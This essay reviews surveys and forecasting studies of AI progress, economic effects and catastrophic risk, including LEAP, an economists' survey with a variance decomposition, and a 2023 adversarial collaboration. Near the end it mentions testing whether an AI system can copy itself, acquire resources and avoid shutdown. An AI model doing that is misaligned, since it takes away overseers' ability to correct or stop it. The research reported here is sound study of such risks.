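The best-known result concerns the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for framing the question this way. Grace and colleagues had tried three versions, and the median answers were all 5% or 10%, so the result does not depend on one exact wording. But all three versions asked people to estimate the probability of extinction.

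A survey that does not mention extinction gives a very different impression. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when researchers were asked what worried them most, only 3% chose a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now.

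The answer format affects estimates of small probabilities even more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. AI researchers may be less affected, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

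Medians of such answers can also exaggerate a change of opinion. Between the third and fourth surveys, the median for the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 47% of respondents to this question had already given at least 10% in 2023, so the median would double as soon as that share passed half.

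### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly to track how each person's views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper that launched the project, describes monthly surveys of experts and the public. The panel started with about 340 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters, people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 1,400 members of the public.

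Panellists explain their forecasts in writing. The first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of explanation, which the institute uses to look for the sources of disagreement. Experts disagreed widely. For example, a quarter of them forecast that drugs discovered by AI would account for at least 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter forecast 10% or less.

The LEAP results show little sign that such disagreements follow professional lines. The institute compared every pair of expert groups on each suitable question, 408 comparisons in all, and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. Most groups had only about 70 people, so the panel could easily miss moderate differences, but a deep division between economists and computer scientists should have shown up. O'Neill and colleagues attribute much of the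 gap between growth forecasts to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists do not. Given the LEAP results, however, the low growth estimates of some economists may reflect what they chose to model more than what their profession expects from AI.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) did find a division between academics and researchers at the leading AI companies. In interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. The sample is small, and explosive growth is more extreme than most of the outcomes LEAP asks about. LEAP might also have missed this division because only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked for the five companies it counted as leading. The leaders of those companies expect more from AI than LEAP's panel does. The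 panel's median expert predicted that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030, below its past trend of 6.8%, whereas Amodei warned of mass unemployment.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

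Headlines that give only the year 2050 leave out the 20% chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century. With that chance included, AGI becomes as likely as not by the late 2050s. The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming, as with the 2050 date, that it arrives this century. These dates describe how uncertain a typical expert is, not the range of opinion on the panel, and experts' own dates could be much further apart. The panel may be too cautious, since the institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert appears to underestimate progress on a hard programming benchmark.

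Experts in the same survey also estimated how important AI would be by 2040 compared with past developments. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans, the top of the scale. The last two add up to 35%, more than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers. The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from averages and the second from medians, but it suggests that some experts expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the panel's demanding definition of AGI.

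LEAP participants had first forecast AI's importance nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average forecast rose, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale. Another 15% moved up by more than one point, and 11% moved down by more than one point.

### The question with three scenarios

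In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panellists which would fit best. Critics objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panellists who expected less progress than this could not choose "none of these".

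One of the report's authors replied that the question asked only for the best match, so someone who expected almost no progress could still choose "slow". The author added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This is a fair answer to the complaint that people who expected almost no progress had no option to choose, but it means that "slow" covers everything from stagnation to quite capable household robots, and the results don't show where in that range a panellist's expectations fell. Calling the scenario "slow" may also have led panellists to regard that much progress as the least they should expect. The institute's 2026 survey of economists also used three scenarios, so the choice of scenarios matters there too.

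The other criticism was about how the institute interpreted the answers. LEAP asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The two would be the same if everyone on the panel were sure to agree in 2030 about what had happened. Otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance to progress so fast that 90% of the panel would call it rapid. In every other case she expects progress to be more ambiguous, and 20% of the panel to call it rapid. Her answer should be

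0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 27%,

although she thinks that there is only a 10% chance of unmistakably rapid progress.

The institute accepted this criticism. By early December 2025 it had corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

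### Experts and the public

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do. In LEAP's first three surveys, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and for more in 21%. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%.

The public is also less hopeful than experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as Portfolio reports. LEAP asked a similar question in spring 2026 and found a much smaller gap, with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expecting a positive effect.

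The experts in the two surveys gave almost the same answer, so most of the difference comes from the public samples. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, and they may have offered different answer options. But LEAP's public sample is largely people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but this cannot fully correct for their unusual interest in taking part in studies. Pew's figure probably better reflects what Americans in general think.

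People's views of AI's effects depend on more than how capable they expect it to become. The public expects less progress than experts do, but on some questions it does not expect smaller effects, good or bad. In LEAP's survey, 39% of the public thought that AI would make people worse at difficult decisions and 36.9% thought it would make them better, while 58.3% of experts expected an improvement. About two-thirds of each group thought that AI would make people worse at forming personal relationships.

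### Who takes part

These results also depend on whom the researchers invited and who replied. AI Impacts invites people who have published in certain research venues. Leading AI companies now publish less in those venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented in its fourth survey. These researchers see new systems first, but they also have a financial interest in the technology, so it is unclear whether including more of them would make the average more accurate.

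Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys do not reply, and the response rate for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) was 15%. In a comment on the paper, a reader argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may have ignored the invitation, which could greatly skew the results. Among those who answered the general question on extinction in 2023, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. If only 20% of the researchers who did not reply would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 24%.

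To limit self-selection bias, AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the survey's content in the invitation, so people had little chance to decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished. Most of the groups AI Impacts compared responded at similar rates, and only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. A large bias therefore seems unlikely, although similar response rates across groups cannot rule out differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents within each group.

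A sample is much more likely to be unrepresentative when people choose an event because of its subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. Self-selection is probably one of the main reasons for the difference, but the Harvard organisers also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked the question more than two years later.

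## Forecasts conditional on a stated level of capability

A conditional forecast is a forecast of an outcome assuming that something else has happened. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of growth and jobs assuming that AI had reached a stated level of capability by 2030. They did this to test an argument that Cunningham, an economist who works on AI, made in 2025.

### Cunningham's argument

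Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree less about three economic questions than about the pace of AI progress: how much AI affects the economy today, how fast people will adopt it, and how easily its services can replace those that people provide.

His comparison of 14 published estimates gives this some support. The highest estimates assume that AI can do nearly all work, while the low ones mostly assume that its abilities stay fixed. Goldman Sachs, for example, assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and left out robots.

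Some forecasts agree partly because they share inputs or methods. Among the low estimates, an International Monetary Fund estimate for Europe reuses Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and savings, and a European Central Bank estimate uses his method. The Bank for International Settlements took its boost of 1.5 percentage points a year from earlier publications, including the Goldman Sachs report.

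But the models also differ in their economics. GATE predicts growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. In the simple bottleneck example given earlier, automating 40% of the work would raise output by at most two-thirds, or about 5% a year if the gain took a decade.

### Who answered, and what they had to suppose

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. They group the industry and policy people as 52 "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

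Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and 121 of these met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and to North Americans. The researchers had hoped to include about 50 very well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but got only two.

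Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. The slow scenario was almost the same as the one LEAP had used. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person up to five days, replace nearly all of a company's customer-service staff, and draft a novel that a mainstream publisher would accept. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

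Respondents first estimated the probability that an expert panel in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match. On average, economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, giving 45% to slow and 13% to rapid. The instructions stressed that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration might delay its use.

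### What they forecast

Respondents then forecast economic outcomes unconditionally, given everything they believed about AI and the world, and then again for each scenario, assuming it came true. The table gives each group's median unconditional forecast, followed by its median forecast for the rapid scenario. Growth is a yearly average over the five years before the date shown. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

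| Outcome | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.5% → 3.3% | 2.5% → 3.7% | 2.5% → 3.7% | 2.4% → 3.5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.5% → 3.5% | 3.0% → 5.3% | 2.5% → 4.0% | 2.8% → 4.5% |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 61.0% → 59.1% | 61.1% → 60.0% | 62.0% → 59.0% | 62.0% → 60.6% |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 58.3% → 55.0% | 60.0% → 54.0% | 58.2% → 54.6% | 60.0% → 57.7% |
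| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 73.2% → 75.0% | 72.9% → 75.0% | 72.1% → 74.4% | 72.0% → 75.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% → 80.0% | 75.0% → 80.0% | 74.5% → 75.0% | 75.0% → 80.0% |

No group's median forecast came near the double-digit growth in the most extreme models, even for the rapid scenario, in which machines surpass people at most mental and physical work. The economists' forecasts for that scenario still describe a large change. Annual growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy about 25% bigger by 2050. The economists also forecast that the richest tenth of households would hold 80% of US wealth, a share they last held in 1939.

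Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. They were still very uncertain, with the median economist giving an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 under rapid progress.

Economists' growth forecasts for 2030 differed even when they assumed the same scenario for AI progress, so they disagree about more than capability. The middle half of their unconditional forecasts ran from 2.0% to 3.0%. This range narrowed only a little under slow progress (1.5–2.2%) and moderate progress (2.2–3.0%), and it widened under rapid progress (2.9–4.5%).

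### How the decomposition works

Karger and colleagues then measured how much each source of disagreement contributes. A person's overall forecast is the sum, over the scenarios, of the probability of each scenario times the outcome expected in it. With two scenarios, rapid progress and everything else, this gives

forecast = p × (growth if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (growth if it is not),

where p is the probability of rapid progress.

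Suppose Ann and Ben both expect 6% growth if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not, but Ann gives rapid progress a 20% chance and Ben gives it 60%. Ann's forecast is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8%, and Ben's is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4%. Carla and Dev both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but Carla expects 4% growth from rapid progress and Dev expects 12%. Their forecasts are 2.4% and 4.0%.

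Ann and Ben's forecasts differ by 1.6 points, and so do Carla and Dev's. Ann and Ben would agree completely if they knew how AI would progress, but Carla and Dev would differ by eight points if they knew progress would be rapid.

The decomposition divides the total variance of the pooled forecasts into four parts. Two of them measure individual uncertainty: how unsure each person is about the outcome within a scenario, and how unsure each person is about which scenario will occur. The other two measure disagreement between people:

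disagreement about effects = P × Var(growth if rapid) + (1 − P) × Var(growth if not rapid)

disagreement about capability = Var(p) × (average growth if rapid − average growth if not)²

P is the group's average probability of rapid progress, and each variance is across forecasters. Within each scenario, forecasters who think it more likely get more weight. For Ann and Ben, disagreement about effects is zero and disagreement about capability is 0.04 × 4² = 0.64. For Carla and Dev, disagreement about effects is 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 and disagreement about capability is zero.

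### What they disagreed about

Each cell of the next table shows the percentage of total variance that comes from disagreement about effects, followed by the percentage that comes from disagreement about capability. Individual uncertainty makes up the rest.

| Outcome | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 16.1 / 0.3 | 14.3 / 0.5 | 10.8 / 0.5 | 17.5 / 0.8 |
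| GDP growth, 2050 | 19.4 / 0.3 | 31.1 / 0.4 | 18.2 / 0.3 | 29.2 / 0.3 |
| Participation rate, 2030 | 11.6 / 0.2 | 15.5 / 0.2 | 15.4 / 0.3 | 22.3 / 0.1 |
| Participation rate, 2050 | 39.7 / 0.2 | 61.7 / 0.7 | 25.4 / 0.2 | 40.9 / 0.2 |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 25.3 / 0.1 | 30.5 / 0.1 | 11.7 / 0.0 | 30.2 / 0.5 |
| Median household income, 2050 | 32.1 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 0.0 | 26.2 / 0.2 | 41.2 / 0.1 |
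| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 19.0 / 0.1 | 18.1 / 0.3 | 28.9 / 0.1 | 22.4 / 0.4 |

In every group and for every outcome, forecasters disagree far more about AI's effects than about its capability. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the disagreement about effects is about fifty times as large as the disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues therefore reject Cunningham's explanation.

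Individual uncertainty is usually larger than either. It accounts for about 84% of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, so these forecasters are much more like the earlier panel of ten unsure economists than the panel with two confident camps. The exception is AI experts' forecasts of the participation rate in 2050, where most of the variance comes from disagreement.

Economists disagree about capability, even though that disagreement accounts for a tiny share of the differences between their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The share is tiny because, as a group, they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20%, roughly the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, raises the overall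 forecast by 0.13 percentage points. For people who expect 18% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, the same change would raise the forecast by about two percentage points.

Cunningham and Karger could therefore both be right about different people. Disagreement about capability matters greatly among people who think very capable AI would transform growth, of whom the survey includes few, and hardly at all among people who think it would not.

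### Problems with the calculation

The decomposition uses only two scenarios, although respondents read three. Karger and colleagues had asked for ranges only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts, so they combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario and inferred each respondent's beliefs about it. If one economist is sure of slow progress and another is sure of moderate progress, the decomposition counts the resulting difference between their forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects, although it comes from disagreement about capability.

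This probably explains little of the result for growth in 2030. The median economist forecast 2.0% growth under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. The quartiles of the probability assigned to slow progress are 43 points apart, and moving that much probability between the two scenarios changes the forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point. The middle half of forecasts within either scenario covers a range about three times as wide.

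Combining the scenarios matters more for how the finding is described. The paper's abstract attributes the disagreement to different beliefs about the effects of "highly capable AI systems". Yet the rapid scenario accounts for only about a third of the economists' disagreement about effects on growth in 2030, and less than a fifth of their disagreement about effects on participation in 2050. The rest comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, largely because economists think those are much more likely. The abstract's wording is accurate only if AI that can do a programmer's work for a week already counts as highly capable, which is arguable.

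The method also gives the two kinds of disagreement unequal weight. Ann and Ben's overall forecasts are as far apart as Carla and Dev's, but Ann and Ben's disagreement counts for 0.64 and Carla and Dev's for 3.2. The same gap between overall forecasts counts for more when it comes from the expected effect of an unlikely scenario than when it comes from the scenario's probability. At the economists' average probability of 14%, it counts for about seven times as much. This exaggerates the finding but does not reverse it, because the economists' entire disagreement about effects on 2030 growth, divided by seven, would still be several times as large as their disagreement about capability.

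Two further choices affect the extremes. The researchers counted growth forecasts above 10% as 10% so that a few outliers would not dominate the variance, which removes most of the difference between Korinek's kind of forecast and a merely optimistic one. They also dropped respondents whose unconditional and rapid forecasts implied an impossible negative variance for the remaining scenario. According to the paper's table, this removed 6–16% of economists' answers and 22–42% of the public's, depending on the question.

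Before giving their own probabilities, respondents also saw the average answers from an earlier LEAP survey, which were 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. The economists gave rapid progress 14%, so they did not simply copy these averages, but seeing them may have pulled respondents' views on capability closer together. The survey showed no comparable averages for how rapid progress would affect growth, although it did display historical growth rates prominently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on that history.

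### Scenarios for 2030, outcomes for 2050

The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, but many of the outcomes are for 2050. Two economists may both assume rapid progress until 2030, but one may think that progress then stops at the level described, and the other that it continues until machines do all work. If the second forecasts much higher economic growth, the decomposition counts the difference as a disagreement about effects, although it comes from a disagreement about capability after 2030.

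Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the participating superforecasters, suggests that this happened. He no longer had his answers to this survey, so he reports those he gave to equivalent LEAP questions in February 2026. He gave rapid progress a 49% chance, the highest of any superforecaster, and slow progress a 3% chance. He forecast that the US economy would grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2.5% a year for the late 2040s.

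He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. The scenario could change the date by a few years, but it hardly affected what he expected for 2050. He suspects other respondents pictured AI that advances quickly until 2030 and then stops, which spared them from making unusual forecasts. If he is right, respondents given the same scenario assumed different AI capabilities in 2050.

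He finds the result more believable for 2030, because he thinks respondents made similar enough assumptions about AI in that year. Most of his disagreement with the median forecast is then plausibly about how fast AI spreads through the economy. For later years, he doubts that AI's capabilities can be separated from the speed of its spread, because very capable AI could found and run new companies that do not have to wait for old ones to change their habits.

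The survey's results fit his explanation but do not establish it. Disagreement about effects accounts for 12% of the variance in economists' forecasts of participation for 2030 and 40% for 2050. For AI experts, the share rises from 16% to 62%. Unmeasured disagreement about AI after 2030 would produce such a rise, but so would real disagreement about effects, because a small difference in how many people leave work each year adds up over two decades.

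Even for 2030, "rapid" is also a wide category, because it has no upper limit and combines writing, research, management and robotics. Respondents may picture anything from AI that barely passes the threshold to AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues concede that such differences may explain some of what they count as disagreement about effects. But they say that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. This is fairly good evidence that respondents pictured similar AI in 2030, but little evidence about what they pictured for 2050.

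People may also accept a scenario without thinking it through. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what would follow if computers could do everything that people do. Once he did, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas". An economist in the survey had eight hours to imagine several such worlds and answer many other questions.

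### Checks on the result

The best check on the survey comes from LEAP, which gave its own panel a shorter version in February and March 2026. The economists on that panel expected faster AI progress than those in the main survey, but not higher growth. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice that in the main survey, and they thought slow progress less likely. Both groups' median unconditional forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5%, and for the rapid scenario the LEAP economists forecast 3.0%, slightly less than the 3.3% in the main survey.

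LEAP's computer scientists differed from its economists in the same way. Their median probability of rapid progress was lower, at 15%, but they expected 5.0% growth in 2030 if it happened. The gap between the two professions' conditional forecasts therefore cannot come from computer scientists thinking rapid progress more likely, though they may have pictured more powerful AI when they read the word "rapid".

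Karger and colleagues also split the economists at the median probability they gave to rapid progress. The group above the median predicted slightly higher growth and slightly lower participation, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. Weighting the economists to match those invited changed some of the headline numbers. For the rapid scenario in 2050, it lowered their median forecast from 4.0% to 3.5% for growth and from 58% to 55% for participation. These changes are small compared with the economists' uncertainty.

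Weighting can correct for age and location but not for opinions that made people more or less willing to take part. Bayesian Investor had expected AI company staff to forecast growth five or ten times as high as they did, and wonders whether only those who expect the least from AI took part. His suspicion is reasonable, since about 2,200 invitations to people in the industry produced 30 completed surveys, but nobody has tested it. If he is right, the survey is missing many of the people whose forecasts started the public argument.

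The survey also covers only the US economy, so its decomposition cannot show why people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Beliefs about capability may affect that disagreement differently.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A forecast of growth *if* AI advances rapidly differs from a forecast of the growth that rapid advances would *cause*. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the difference with an election. Forecasters might say that a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win in 2026. They could be right even if a Democratic victory did the economy no harm, because the Democrats might win when the economy is already bad and voters blame the Republican president.

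AI forecasts have the same problem, because scenarios with rapid AI progress probably differ from others in more than their AI. They are more likely to have had heavy investment, plentiful energy and no war that cut off the supply of chips. Suppose economic growth depends only on investment, and is 3% in an investment boom and 2% otherwise. A boom has a 50% chance of happening, and AI advances rapidly in 40% of booms but only 10% of other cases. Booms then account for 80% of the cases with rapid progress, so a good forecaster expects growth of 2.8% if progress is rapid and 2.4% if it is not. These forecasts differ by 0.4 percentage points even though AI has no effect on growth in this example.

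This affects one of the study's most quotable results, that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. Karger and colleagues took the difference between the economists' forecasts of labour force participation under slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%), and applied those 4.2 points to the 270 million people in the US who are now 16 or over and not in the armed forces or institutions. They rounded the result, 11 million, down to 10 million. A footnote explains that the gap is not a clean estimate of AI's causal effect. The figure also counts people who have left the labour force, some of whom might have chosen to stop working in a richer country.

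The distinction also affects the decomposition. If Carla imagines rapid progress during a trade war and Dev imagines it without one, some of the eight points between them come from different assumptions about trade, but the calculation would count all eight as disagreement about what AI does.

Forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by specifying more of the background. They could forecast growth under rapid and slow progress with the same investment and trade policy and no war, then repeat this for other combinations. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but not for AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar with AI forecasters, though no study has shown how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can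 reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

### Which policies they support

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. The table shows the percentage of each group that supported four of them.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation, up to $25,000 a year | 71.8 | 69.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
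| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 57.1 |

The other two were a "Manhattan Project" of federal spending on AI, which 55.8% of economists supported, and a tax on heavy use of electricity for AI, which 45.9% opposed.

Forecasts of growth and jobs explain little of the difference in policy preferences between economists and the public. Economists' median unconditional forecasts for 2030 were 2.5% growth and 61% labor force participation, and the public's were 2.4% and 62%. Yet the public was four times as likely to support guaranteed jobs, even though economists expected that policy to raise participation more than any of the others. The difference probably comes from what people value, or from what they think each policy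 would cost.

Respondents said whether they supported each policy in general, not whether they would support it after rapid progress. Some economists wrote that retraining might not keep up if AI advanced faster than people could learn, and some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable. Economists' preference for modest measures may therefore depend partly on their belief that rapid progress is unlikely.

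### What a better test would specify

A better survey would describe AI's capabilities in the year being forecast. For a forecast of growth in 2050, it would ask respondents to assume what AI can do in 2040 and 2050 as well as in 2030. The descriptions should treat mental work, robotics and cost separately, and should distinguish AI that slightly surpasses people from AI that far surpasses them. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, called for more measures of AI capabilities as well as more forecasts of their economic effects. With such measures, a scenario could specify a level of performance instead of describing progress only as "rapid".

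The survey should also include a separate question about adoption. Karger and colleagues came close by asking in what share of working hours people would use generative AI. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist said 62% and the median superforecaster 33%. This gap may reflect a large disagreement about adoption, but a low figure could also mean that AI does the work with no person to assist. A clearer question would be what share of all work AI does, with or without people. Researchers could then hold both capability and adoption fixed and see how much growth forecasts still differ.

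Respondents should give their own probabilities before they see anyone else's, and the sample should include enough people who expect explosive growth for researchers to compare them with those who do not. Researchers could also simplify the analysis by replacing each person's scenario probabilities with the group's average and recalculating the overall forecasts. The group had disagreed about capability if the forecasts converged, as Ann's and Ben's would, and about effects if they stayed apart, as Carla's and Dev's would.

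## Structured exchanges between people who disagree

Survey respondents cannot question each other, so two people who give different forecasts may never learn whether they disagree about AI or just read the question differently. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to work out why their forecasts differed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together. The project tests whether disagreement about AI's capabilities explains differing forecasts of catastrophe, an outcome that the survey of economists left out.

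### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected each of them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The institute began its search for them with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

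All 22 participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

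By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The concerned participants' final forecasts still ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

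Opponents in other fields also seldom convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said that it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds, and a single probability cannot show that kind of progress.

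Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups had not understood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different general views of how the world works.

They found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement, because members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This evidence is stronger for the sceptics, who spent more than twice as long on the project. Before it began, the institute also had them read a series of essays making the case for concern.

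### How to score a crux

To test whether different expectations about what would happen by 2030 explained the groups' disagreement, the institute looked for cruxes that would be resolved by then. Participants and staff thought of about 250. The staff turned 33 of these into questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

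One score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects the answer to change her own forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts catastrophe at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because

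0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25%.

The score depends partly on how likely each answer is, so an event that would terrify everyone but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening is a poor crux.

Another score, the value of discrimination, measures how much two people should expect the answer to change the gap between them. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and the question is whether testers will find certain dangerous abilities in an AI system by 2030. The concerned forecaster thinks this has a 50% chance, and would move to 35% if it happened and 15% if it did not. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap is now 24 points. It would widen to 29.5 points if testers found the abilities and narrow to 14.5 if they did not. Taking 30% as a compromise probability, the expected gap is

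0.30 × 29.5 + 0.70 × 14.5 = 19 points.

The expected gap shrinks because the two forecasters disagree about how likely the discovery is. A consistent forecaster's expected future forecast is the same as her present one. So if both had given the discovery the same chance, such as 30%, the expected gap would have stayed at 24 points however far the answer moved them, provided that the concerned forecaster remained the more worried of the two either way.

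One of the project's best cruxes, similar to this example, was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the pairs of opponents by how much the answer should narrow their disagreement. For the pair in the middle of this ranking, they expected the answer to reduce the gap by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

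The figure is probably so small partly because the groups had fairly similar expectations for 2030. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. This counts against the idea that disagreement about catastrophe comes from disagreement about what AI will be able to do in the next few years. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would still worry more after a real demonstration of dangerous abilities, and concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

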